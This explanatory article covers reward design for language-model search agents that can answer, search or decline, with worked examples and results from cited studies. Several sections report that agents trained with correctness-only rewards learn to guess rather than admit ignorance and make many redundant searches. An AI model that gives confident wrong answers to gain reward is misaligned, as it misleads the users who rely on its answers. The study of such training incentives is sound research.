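# Reward design for language-model agents that can answer, search or decline

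## How search agents are trained and what they can choose

A large language model answers questions from facts stored in its weights during training, called parametric knowledge. This knowledge has gaps and stops at the date of the training data. A search agent is a language model that can also query a search tool and read the results before responding. It can answer a question from memory, search, or decline, which means ending without an answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

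Developers usually shape the choice between the three with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a large number of questions, a scoring rule turns each attempt into a number (the reward), and training makes the behaviour behind high rewards more frequent. Most of the rules that researchers have tried fit one pattern. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ (the error penalty), declining earns a (the decline credit), and every search costs c (the search price). An agent that makes n searches before it responds therefore receives:

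- 1 − cn for a correct answer
- −λ − cn for a wrong answer
- a − cn for declining

The simplest choice is to set c, λ and a to zero. Under this correctness-only reward, a right answer earns 1, and either a wrong answer or declining earns 0. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in *Search-R1*, and their set-up became the standard.

### One question through the loop

Older systems retrieved passages once, added them to the question and generated an answer. In a search agent, the model itself decides when to search, what to search for and how to use the results (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*).

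Jin and colleagues show how the Search-R1 agent answers the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The agent first reasons that it needs to identify the singer, and sends the query "Curious fragrance information". The top passage names Britney Spears. The agent then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It now has enough evidence to answer, but it sends a third query, about the location of McComb, before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra query as self-verification, but it is also a small case of over-searching. A comparison model, which they trained with reinforcement learning but without a search tool, guesses that the singer is Beyoncé and answers "Houston".

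A search agent works by extending a single text. The model writes its reasoning, then a query between two markers. At the closing marker, the surrounding program pauses the model, runs the query, adds the retrieved passages to the text and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a line to tell it that the action was incorrect and that it should rethink. The text ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches a limit. The complete text, including the reasoning, searches, results and final response, is called a trajectory.

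Search-R1 searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a fixed retriever, E5, which returns the three passages closest to the query. The limit is four actions, and in the printed trajectories the agent can make four searches and still answer. The average score over seven question sets was 0.431 with three passages per query, 0.375 with one and 0.400 with five. A fixed corpus and a cap on steps make agents comparable. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) still used the same protocol in November 2026, with the same 21 million passages, three results per query and at most four searches.

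Search-R1's prompt states that the model can search any number of times and can answer directly once it needs no further outside knowledge. It doesn't mention declining, although the model could still write "I don't know" in the space for the answer. Later papers make declining an explicit option. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to output "I DON'T KNOW" if the reasoning process cannot solve the question, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines declining as a possible final output, separate from every answer.

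### Scoring the final answer

Search-R1's reward depends only on the agent's final answer. A program extracts that answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer string, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called exact match, is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but crude. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the agent found a passage about the band's "self-titled debut studio album", often referred to as "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so a defensible answer was scored as a failure.

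In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) considered exact match too strict and trained with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the given answer that appears in the reference and the share of the reference that appears in the given answer. If the answer is "McComb" and the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", these shares, counted in words, are 1 and 1/2, so F1 is 2/3, while exact match gives 0. Chen and colleagues also give 0.1 to a response that has no overlap but follows the required format, so "I don't know" and a wrong answer with no overlap both earn 0.1 if they are correctly formatted. The Weezer answer still has an F1 of 0 because it shares no word with its reference. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues use a second language model to judge correctness during training.

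When an agent searches, most of the text in a trajectory may be Wikipedia passages that the model did not write, and ordinary training would adjust the model's probability of producing them. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, so that only the words the model generated count towards the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Their agent built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without it.

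### Learning from outcomes

A search agent can learn without examples of good searches. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that a question, its reference answer and a reliable scoring function are enough. Many developers still begin with a warm start, which is supervised training on example trajectories, mainly to teach the format of tool calls and the basic order of steps. Zhang and colleagues use 5,000 trajectories from a stronger model for their warm start. Search-R1 skips this stage and applies reinforcement learning directly, on the combined training questions of two datasets.

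A reward of 1 means little by itself: on an easy question it is routine, and on a hard one it is news. Training needs a baseline to compare it with. Group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), gets the baseline by letting the agent attempt the same question several times. Each trajectory then receives an advantage,

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

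and training makes the model's own words in a trajectory more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Limits on the size of each update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, keep the changes gradual.

In an invented group of five attempts at the fragrance question under the correctness-only reward, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

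| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two searches, answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.22 |
| Three searches, answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.22 |
| No search, answers "Houston" | 0 | −0.82 |
| One search, answers "Kentwood, Louisiana" | 0 | −0.82 |
| Four searches, declines | 0 | −0.82 |

The advantage applies to the whole trajectory, so the unnecessary third search gets as much reinforcement as the two useful ones. The agent that admitted failure scores as badly as the agent that said "Houston", so agents trained this way tend to stop declining to answer.

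If all five attempts fail or all five succeed, every reward equals the average, and the agent learns nothing from the group. Lin and colleagues describe a variant called DAPO that filters out such questions and samples others instead.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one of the five trajectories declines and the other four answer wrongly, with a = 0 and no deduction for searching. The reward is 0 for the decline and −λ for each wrong answer, so the average is −0.8λ and the standard deviation is 0.4λ. The decline gets an advantage of 0.8λ/0.4λ = 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, so a penalty of 0.1 and a penalty of 10 push the model equally hard in this group. Yang and colleagues prove this for any group that contains only declines and wrong answers, and they drop the division for that reason. If a group includes a correct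 answer, the advantages do depend on λ, but hard questions produce many groups without one.

Search-R1 uses PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) by default, an older algorithm in which a second network supplies the baseline by learning to predict the expected reward. Jin and colleagues also tried the group-relative version, with five trajectories per question. It learned faster, but the reward could collapse late in training. PPO scored much higher with the base 7-billion-parameter model (0.431 against 0.350), while the group-relative method scored slightly higher with the instruction-tuned version (0.396 against 0.385). Chen, Liu, Zhang and their respective colleagues all use group-relative training.

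### Four situations and the right response in each

Whether an agent ought to answer, search or decline depends on where the answer is, if there is one.

| Situation | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | A fact it recalls reliably | Answer without searching |
| The model does not know, but search would find it | The singer's birthplace | Search, then answer |
| Search will not find it | A fact missing from the corpus | Search within reason, then decline |
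| The question has no answer | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | Decline and say why, usually without searching |

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by whether the model's memory, the retrieved passages, both or neither contained the answer. It counts a question as known if the model, sampled repeatedly without any passages, answers correctly more often than a set threshold. Of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, 564 (16%) counted as known for Llama-3-8B. Another 1,887 (52%) were not known, but the passages contained the answer. For the remaining 1,159, almost a third, neither source had it. These counts rest on a single retrieval of three passages, so an agent that can rephrase its query and search again would presumably find answers to some of the remaining questions. The counts also depend on the model. For the older Llama-2-7B, only 244 of the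 same questions counted as known. A label such as "needs a search" therefore applies to a question only for a particular model and corpus.

When neither source has the answer, Sun and colleagues mark even the correct answer as a response to avoid in their training data. They argue that rewarding a correct answer without support encourages speculation. Exact match cannot enforce this standard, because a lucky guess and a well-supported answer are the same string.

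The hard part for the agent is telling a search that will fail from one that is about to succeed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, stress that a retriever returns its top passages even when nothing in the index answers the query. The agent has to recognize from the text that the passages are irrelevant. One of Jin and colleagues' failed cases shows what can happen when it doesn't. The question asked who directed a film with the actor Steve Cochran and the man who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in *Bonanza*. The agent identified the second actor as Ray Teal, sent the same query about the two men twice, and got the same unhelpful passage both times. Its fourth query named the director Sam Peckinpah, whom no earlier passage in the printed excerpt had mentioned. The agent then wrote that Peckinpah had directed both actors in *The Wild Bunch* and gave him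 as its answer. The reference answer was Louis King. A better query might have found him, but the agent should have declined given the evidence it had.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) collects three kinds of questions with no answer. Some ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise (the tigers' eggs), and some leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. The paper also counts asking for clarification or explaining what is wrong with the question as declining. Searching cannot find the winner of the 2030 World Cup, but it can still help with some unanswerable questions, because models declined more often when the retrieved passages contained evidence against an answer.

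### Accuracy, precision and decline rate

Suppose an agent faces ten questions. It answers five correctly, answers three wrongly and declines two.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly: 5/10, or 50%.
- Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct: 5/8, or 62.5%.
- The decline rate is the share of questions declined: 2/10, or 20%.

Suppose an agent gets five of ten questions right, gets three wrong and declines two. If it instead guesses on those two and gets one right, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, its precision falls from 62.5% to 60%, and its decline rate drops to zero. Accuracy alone would show an improvement, although the user now receives four wrong answers instead of three. Precision alone is just as easy to inflate. An agent that correctly answers one easy question and declines the other nine has a precision of 100% and an accuracy of 10%.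 The two measures are equal when the agent never declines, so the gap between them depends on how much it declines. Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 41.25%, a precision of 50.76% and a decline rate of 18.75% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training with search rewards.

The test questions mostly come from a few public sets. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue contain multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one place, as the fragrance question does. Natural Questions covers general factual questions. Every question in these sets has a reference answer, so declining always lowers accuracy, even when the agent's searches turned up nothing. Sun and colleagues count a decline as correct when neither memory nor the passages held the answer, so their "accuracy" differs from the measure described above. Xie and colleagues report two figures, the share of answerable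 questions the agent answers correctly and the share of unanswerable questions it declines.

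## Which prices make answering, searching or declining the best choice

Given the prices c, λ and a, whether answering, searching or declining is best depends on the chance p that the agent's current best answer is right and on how much another search would raise that chance. We assume for now that the agent knows both.

### Answering against declining

Take an agent that has finished searching. If it answers, it earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so over many such questions answering is worth an average of

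p − λ(1 − p).

Declining is worth a. Answering is the better choice if p − λ(1 − p) > a, which rearranges to

p > (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Under the correctness-only reward it is zero, so a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right still has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". With a = 0, a penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. A decline credit also raises the threshold. With λ = 0, a credit of 0.5 puts it at 0.5. A credit of 1 puts it at 1, so even an agent certain of its answer gains nothing by answering instead of declining.

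In pattern recognition, this rule is called the reject option, and the standard analysis is C. K. Chow's from 1970. A classifier that is penalized 1 for an error and t for a rejection should reject whenever its most likely class has a probability below 1 − t. Setting λ = 0 and a = 1 − t in the formula above gives the same threshold. For search agents, Yang and colleagues prove the case with a = 0.

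Two reward schemes with the same threshold can lead an agent to different choices when the search price c is above zero. The threshold is 0.5 both with λ = 1 and a = 0 and with λ = 0 and a = 0.5, but a right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one in the first scheme and only 1 more in the second. Relative to that difference, a search price of 0.1 is twice as large in the second scheme, so a developer who switches from the first to the second has to halve c to keep the agent's choices the same.

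### What a search is worth

A search earns nothing by itself. It pays only through the response that follows it, and the agent can choose that response after seeing the results:

value of searching once = −c + the expected value of the better of answering and declining afterwards.

The agent should search if the expected value of its best response after seeing the results, minus c, exceeds the value of its best response now. The value of information is the expected improvement from seeing the results, before subtracting c. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). A search has no value if no result would change the agent's response, even if the results would make the agent more confident. The third query about McComb in the fragrance example was probably such a search.

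Dong and colleagues applied the rule to questions an agent can ask its user. The agent estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the replies to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. One of their tasks mixes guessing an animal, worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, so the same degree of doubt justifies more questions about a patient than about an animal. With a fixed confidence threshold, the agent would treat the two cases the same. Across four tasks and several penalty sizes, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

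Costs and benefits can be compared only on a common scale. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a document that costs £5 to read, where a relevant find saves £200 in litigation. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, do the same for a web agent. If tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) cost $1 per million and one more correct answer is worth $0.20, a thousand tokens cost the equivalent of 0.005 of a correct answer. On one of their test sets, allowing up to three searches raised average use from 1,069 tokens to 6,829 per question and accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%. The accuracy gain was 0.042 of a correct answer per question, and the extra tokens cost the equivalent of about 0.029, so searching was worthwhile on average, but only by a small margin.

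The document-screening paper also notes that stopping is always right when even perfect information would be worth no more than its cost. For an agent about to answer, perfect information would raise the expected reward from p − λ(1 − p) to 1, a gain of (1 + λ)(1 − p). Once p reaches 1 − c/(1 + λ), this gain is no greater than the search cost c, so no search can improve the expected reward after subtracting that cost.

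### A worked example

Suppose the agent's first guess is right with probability 0.3, searching subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and declining earns 0. With probability s, the search succeeds and the best answer is then right with probability 0.9. Otherwise that probability is only 0.25, because a failed search is slight evidence against the first guess. The evidence cannot be much stronger when s is small, because the agent can always keep its first guess, so its average chance of being right after a search cannot be lower than 0.3.

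| Penalty and chance of success | Answer now | Decline now | Search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, s = 0.5 | −0.40 | 0 | **0.30** |
| λ = 1, s = 0.1 | −0.40 | **0** | −0.02 |
| λ = 0, s = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | **0.475** |
| λ = 0, s = 0.1 | **0.30** | 0 | 0.215 |

With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A successful search leads to an answer worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the agent declines after a failed one. At s = 0.5, searching is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.30. At s = 0.1, it is worth 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, so the agent should decline without searching.

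When λ = 0, the agent never declines. At s = 0.1, it gives its first guess without searching. At s = 0.5, it searches, but if the search fails it still answers, even though the answer is then three times as likely to be wrong as right.

Much of the value of searching comes from the option to decline afterwards. If the agent in the first row had to answer even after a failed search, that answer would be worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and searching would be worth only 0.05 instead of 0.30.

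The penalty also changes how readily the agent searches. With λ = 0, searching is worthwhile only if s is above 0.23, because the agent can expect a reward of 0.3 from guessing without a search. With λ = 1, the guess is worthless, and searching is worthwhile from s = 0.125. Raising λ further makes searching less attractive again. At λ = 3, a successful search leads to an answer worth only 0.6, so s has to exceed 0.17. At λ = 9, even an answer with a 0.9 chance of being correct has an expected reward of zero, so the agent should decline every question like this one without searching. A developer who sets a very high penalty to reduce fabrications may therefore get an agent that also stops searching.

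When the same agent knows a fact well, with p = 0.95, answering at once is worth 0.90 under λ = 1 and 0.95 under λ = 0. By the limit above, even a search that always revealed the truth would only match answering at once under λ = 1, and real searches do worse.

### Stopping after several searches

An agent that may search again faces the same comparison after every result. The value of its position is the largest of three numbers: the value of answering, the value of declining, and the expected value of its position after one more search, minus c. This is an optimal stopping problem.

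What usually brings the search to an end is that failures are informative. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent looking through records for a missing detail, with a human it can ask instead. Let r be the chance that the detail is in the records at all, and h the chance that one search finds it if it is there. By Bayes' rule, after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

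r·h(1 − h)^k / (1 − r + r(1 − h)^k).

With r = 0.625 and h = 0.8, the chance of success is 0.5 for the first search, 0.2 for the second and 0.05 for the third. At the prices of the worked example with λ = 1, a search is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 0.125. The agent should therefore search, search again if that fails, and decline after the second failure. Wang and colleagues prove that for a single agent with no other work left, the best policy uses thresholds on the number of failed searches.

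The model excludes r = 1 because an agent certain that the answer exists would never give up. Its chance of success would stay at h however many searches failed. The formula also treats searches as independent attempts, but in the *Bonanza* example the agent sent the same query twice and got the same passage back, so the second search had no chance of success.

Search-R1 itself shows diminishing returns from searching. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) reports that its accuracy on 200 questions was 18.5% with no search, then 34%, 43%, 46% and 47% with fixed limits of one to four searches. If each search carried a penalty of 0.1 and wrong answers carried none, a developer who had to set one limit for all questions would allow a single search, because the second adds only 9 points. A rule that depends on the question could do better. Of the 523 searches the agent made when it decided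 for itself when to stop, 143 (27.3%) came at a point where it could already have answered correctly. With hindsight, one could remove a quarter of all its searches without losing any correct answers. In ten cases, the extra searching led the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

An agent that looks only one search ahead can decline when searching would be better. In a two-hop question, the first search may identify the singer but leave the birthplace unknown. Suppose each of the two searches succeeds with probability 0.7, and the agent needs both to reach an answer that is 0.9 likely to be correct. The first search on its own lowers the reward by 0.1 and brings no gain, so a one-step rule with λ = 1 would decline. The full two-search plan has an expected reward of −0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.22.

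The same problem arises within a single stretch of reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a model decline at any token. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns *a*. The model declines as soon as the expected reward of continuing drops below *a*. They prove that if the model knows that expected reward exactly, this rule never does worse than always finishing or deciding only at the start. Deciding at a fixed later point can do better, because some reasoning that looks hopeless still leads to a right answer.

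To estimate the expected reward, Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether the final answer would be right. On competition mathematics, where Phi-3-mini solves 16% of the problems, using these predictions to decline nine problems in ten raised precision to 64%. The best method that decided before generation reached 34%. Their rule implies that a lower credit for declining reduces precision, although they write that it raises it. A lower credit lets weaker attempts through, and in their results precision rises with the decline rate.

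A search agent using this rule would sometimes stop too soon, because the rule calculates the value of continuing as if the agent could not decline later. With a decline credit of 0.1 added to the first row of the worked example, searching and then having to answer is worth 0.05, so the agent would decline at once. If the agent can decline after a failed search, searching is worth 0.35.

### Three ways to charge for a search

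The agent loses c for every search, whatever happens next. After n searches, it has lost cn whether it answers or declines, so this loss doesn't affect which of the two is better. The threshold for answering rather than declining depends on λ and a, and stays the same even after ten fruitless searches. The penalty c matters when the agent is deciding whether to search.

The separation is incomplete because λ also affects the benefit of searching, and a high c leaves the agent with less evidence when it chooses its response. But no flat search penalty can make declining better than answering when λ = 0 and a = 0. If a developer raises c to curb over-searching and leaves λ and a at zero, the ideal agent searches less and guesses more.

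Some rewards deduct the search charge only if the answer is correct. A correct answer after n searches then earns 1 − cn, a wrong one still loses λ, and declining still earns a. Others multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount d that shrinks with every search. In both designs, searching reduces only the reward for a correct answer, so deducting the charge is the same as multiplying by d = 1 − cn.

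| Charge | Reward for a right answer | Answering threshold | Cost of a failed search before declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 − cn | (a + λ)/(1 + λ) | c |
| Only if right | 1 − cn | (a + λ)/(1 − cn + λ) | 0 |
| Multiplicative | d | (a + λ)/(d + λ) | 0 |

Under the last two pricing schemes, a hopeless search before declining carries no penalty. In the question with λ = 1 and s = 0.1, an agent charged a flat price should decline immediately. If the price applies only when the agent is right, searching is worth 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1) = 0.07, so it should search. It should continue even after two failures, when the next search has a 0.05 chance of success. This may suit a developer whose agent gives up too easily, but it is a poor fit where every search costs real money, because the reward ignores the cost of the searches that found nothing.

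The other difference is that the threshold rises with each search. If each search multiplies the reward by 0.8, with λ = 1 and a = 0, the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.61 after two searches (d = 0.64) and 0.66 after three. An agent that is 65% sure of its answer should give it after two searches but withhold it after three, although the answer is equally useful to the reader in both cases. A decline credit strengthens the effect. With λ = 0 and a = 0.5, four searches reduce d to 0.41, below the credit, so the agent does better to decline even when it knows its answer is right. Without a penalty or a credit, the threshold stays at zero however steep the discount.

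Applying the discount to the penalty as well would keep the threshold constant when a = 0, but it would also reduce the penalty for a wrong answer the longer the agent searched.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study a model that may retrieve once and cannot decline. If it retrieves, its reward for a correct answer is multiplied by a discount d. The model should therefore retrieve if d times its chance of answering correctly afterwards is at least its chance of answering correctly without retrieval. The effective price of retrieving is (1 − d) times the chance of answering correctly afterwards, so it is lower for hard questions than for easy ones. They drew d at random between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question, so retrieving reduced the reward for a correct answer by 35% to 90%. Over 1,000 questions about obscure facts, always retrieving raised accuracy from 22.6% to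 57.8% but earned a slightly lower average reward than never retrieving (0.213 against 0.226).

### Rules tested without training

Researchers have also applied such rules directly, in a program built around a trained model. *Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026) reports a small test with rewards ten times those in the worked example: +10 for a right answer, −10 for a wrong one, −1 for a retrieval and 0 for declining. The 60 questions were about invented countries, people and treaties, described in 25 short documents, so the model, GPT-4.1, could not know the answers from memory.

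Di Gioia's rule samples five answers and computes their entropy, a measure of how much they disagree. It retrieves if it estimates that doing so would lower the entropy by more than 1. It then answers if the remaining entropy is at most 0.25, which requires all five answers to agree, and otherwise declines.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Retrievals | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
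| Never retrieve | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | −10.00 |
| Always retrieve | 49 | 11 | 0 | 60 | +5.33 |
| Di Gioia's rule | 30 | 13 | 17 | 38 | +2.20 |

The rule earned less than half as much as retrieving every time. It declined 17 questions, all without retrieving, although one retrieval led to a right answer in more than four cases out of five. Di Gioia presents the test as a demonstration that the rule can run on a real model, and chose the retrieval cost so that the rule would sometimes decline. Di Gioia counts the 17 as cases where retrieval was not worth its cost, but at the stated payoffs, retrieving and answering was worth 5.33 on average and declining was worth nothing.

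The problem with the rule is that it compares the drop in entropy with the penalty for a retrieval and ignores the payoffs of +10 and −10. In five cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same invented answer all five times, so the entropy was zero, a retrieval could not reduce it, and the agent gave the wrong answer. The test also favored the rule, because the program fetched the documents to estimate the drop but applied the penalty only if the rule then called for a retrieval.

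Di Gioia's main experiments are simulations in which the agent chooses which source to use and when to stop. In one, a patient deteriorates while the agent waits for tests, and a blood test takes 5 time steps while an MRI scan takes 45. An agent that counted the delay against each test finished with the patient at 93 on a scale of 100, while one that always ordered the most informative test finished at 57. Adding a sensible stopping rule to the second agent gained less than 4 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from picking the faster test. An agent can't learn to do this from a reward that charges the same price c for every search.

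In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before it begins, when the tools have unequal costs. The payoff is 1 if the selection contains every tool the task needs, minus a price per unit of the tools' total cost. If only the next tool is considered, adding it is worthwhile when the expected gain divided by its cost is at least the price. But a task may need several tools together, so their method compares stopping with the best longer selection. It trains a small classifier to make this choice, weighting each mistake by the payoff it loses.

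On 67 retail customer-service tasks, the method earned 0.400 per task, and the best possible score with hindsight was 0.513. A rival method, which stopped once the current selection seemed likely enough to be sufficient, earned 0.352. Its rule leaves out how much better the next selection would be, which the decision depends on. The advantage over this rival held on most of the 1,343 tasks in five domains, but the 28 airline tasks were too few to show whether it held there. In live runs the agent received an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, or 37% fewer, with no detectable loss of success.

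These results support comparing marginal value with cost, but only for part of a search agent's problem. Feng and colleagues include neither declining nor a penalty for errors, and they fix the number of tools before the agent sees any output.

### What the agent has to estimate

The analysis so far takes p and s as given, but a model has to estimate them, and its raw estimates of p can be very poor. When Ding and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B how confident it was in its answers, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors that large would push an agent's estimate of p above almost any threshold on questions it mostly gets wrong. Ding and colleagues cut the gap to 0.029 by fitting a curve on separate questions to convert stated confidence into observed accuracy.

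Models can choose well when given accurate probabilities. Ding and colleagues also tested a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize and checking a box shrinks the reward. Qwen3-8B played optimally in 94% of the games when told the probabilities. Without them it played optimally in 23%, which was possible only by luck. When it had the probabilities but its explicit reasoning was switched off, it played optimally in only 20%. On the factual questions, however, supplying the corrected confidence raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

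The agent needs accurate values of p if the developer fixes λ and a. If the developer instead fixes the share of questions to decline, such as the least promising tenth, the agent only has to rank the questions correctly, as Davidov and colleagues point out.

The value of the next search is much harder to predict. Ning and colleagues ran the same agent repeatedly from the same starting point, with and without search, on 1,632 questions. Search raised the chance of a correct answer by 5.7 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between questions (standard deviation 21.4 points). None of the predictors they tested explained as much as 2% of that variation, even with 1,100 training questions. Past results did improve predictions of whether the agent would succeed, but 99.9% of that improvement came from knowing how hard the question was rather than whether search would help.

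Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, reach a similar result with a different method. From a model's internal activations, they could predict fairly well whether it needed a tool, but they could not reliably predict whether the tool would improve the answer. Whether the model needs a tool depends only on the model and the question, but whether the tool helps also depends on what the search engine returns. On a task that asks for descriptions of people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better option for each question with hindsight would have scored 0.94.

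Their figures also show that free evidence can make a decision worse, contrary to an assumption built into the value of information. An ideal reader ignores a useless passage, but a language model may believe it. Among 150 descriptions that the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote well from memory, 32% got worse when it had to search first. For such a model, a search can have a negative value even at c = 0.

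Getting better estimates can leave an agent worse off. Ning and colleagues tried a check in which the agent answers twice from memory and searches only if the answers differ. Compared with always searching, this saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210 of them, and accuracy fell by 1.87 points. At their reference price, the agent did worse overall than if it had searched every time.

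## What happens when only correct answers are rewarded

Under the correctness-only reward, an ideal agent would never decline and would search whenever a search might help. Trained agents do decline less and search more, but the search tool and the wording of the prompt also affect how often they decline.

### Fewer declines after training

Liu, Yin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the ReSearch agent, which Chen and colleagues had trained from it with a correctness-only reward. Both models answered the same 80 multi-hop questions with a search tool, under a prompt that permits "I don't know". After training, the decline rate was 3.65% instead of 18.75%. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, and precision only from 50.76% to 53.24%. Converted to whole questions, the results are:

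| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

The trained agent declined 3 of the 80 questions, down from 15. It gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones, and was wrong on 45% of the questions. With 80 questions, the small gain in precision could be chance, but the drop in declines is hard to explain that way. (Three out of 80 is 3.75%, so the printed 3.65% is probably a slip.)

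Zhang, Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in four agents that they trained with no credit for declining. The agents declined 0.2% to 1.7% of multi-hop questions and answered 44% to 52% incorrectly.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the agent declines a question with probability d and is right with probability p when it answers, its average reward is (1 − d)p. A decline earns 0, which is (1 − d)p below the average, while an answer earns p on average, which is dp above it. With d = 0.2 and p = 0.1, declines earn 0.08 less than the average and answers earn 0.02 more. Training therefore shifts the agent from declining towards answering on every question it sometimes gets right, however rarely.

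If the agent has no chance of answering a question correctly, every attempt earns 0 and the agent learns nothing from the question. It learns to guess on questions where guessing sometimes works, and the habit carries over to the hopeless ones.

To measure how often a model declines when it should, Yang and colleagues took questions with a known source passage and hid every passage that let the retriever find the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 47% of these questions. They then trained it with the Search-R1 recipe on questions that all had answers, and within 100 steps the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

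The untrained model's 47% decline rate overstates how well it recognized missing evidence. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was hidden than when it was available. The untrained model must therefore have declined well over a third of the questions whose answers were in the corpus. Some of those declines were sensible, because a 7-billion-parameter model often fails to find a passage that is in the corpus. But much of what training removed was a general tendency to decline that depended only weakly on whether the evidence was available.

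### How much of the effect comes from the prompt

Under their own prompts, the seven released search agents that Yang and colleagues tested declined at most 0.2% of the questions whose evidence was hidden. Training explains only part of this. When the prompt permitted declining, Search-R1 declined 36.6% of the same questions, and 30.2% when the evidence was available. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B declined 49.2% with the evidence hidden. For Search-R1, changing the prompt therefore made a difference of 36 points, and training a difference of about 13.

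Search-R1 kept much more of its willingness to decline than the models Yang and colleagues trained themselves, possibly because its training prompt never mentioned declining. The agent would then have declined rarely during training, and a reward can only discourage behaviour that occurs. If this explanation is right, a developer who adds "you may say I don't know" to the training prompt without changing the reward could end up with an agent that declines less than one trained with a prompt that doesn't mention declining.

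### The same loss without a search tool

Models that cannot search also decline less often after training that rewards only correct answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward. They tested the models before and after training on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing quantity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the questions in one such set before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training. They call this drop the hallucination tax.

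Changing the training problems mostly prevented this. In a second run, 10% of them were replaced with unanswerable versions, and "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85% instead of 90%. This fits the calculation above, because the new problems reward declining where a correctness-only reward gives no signal. But a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and needed a larger share of unanswerable training problems before it learned to decline.

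The mathematics training also changed behaviour on factual questions. After it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. However, all of the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline almost any factual question would have scored just as well.

### More searches, many of them redundant

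In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward for the final answer alone. The share of trajectories without any search fell to almost zero by step 50. The share of redundant searches, which they define as searches made after the agent already had enough evidence, kept rising and approached 50%.

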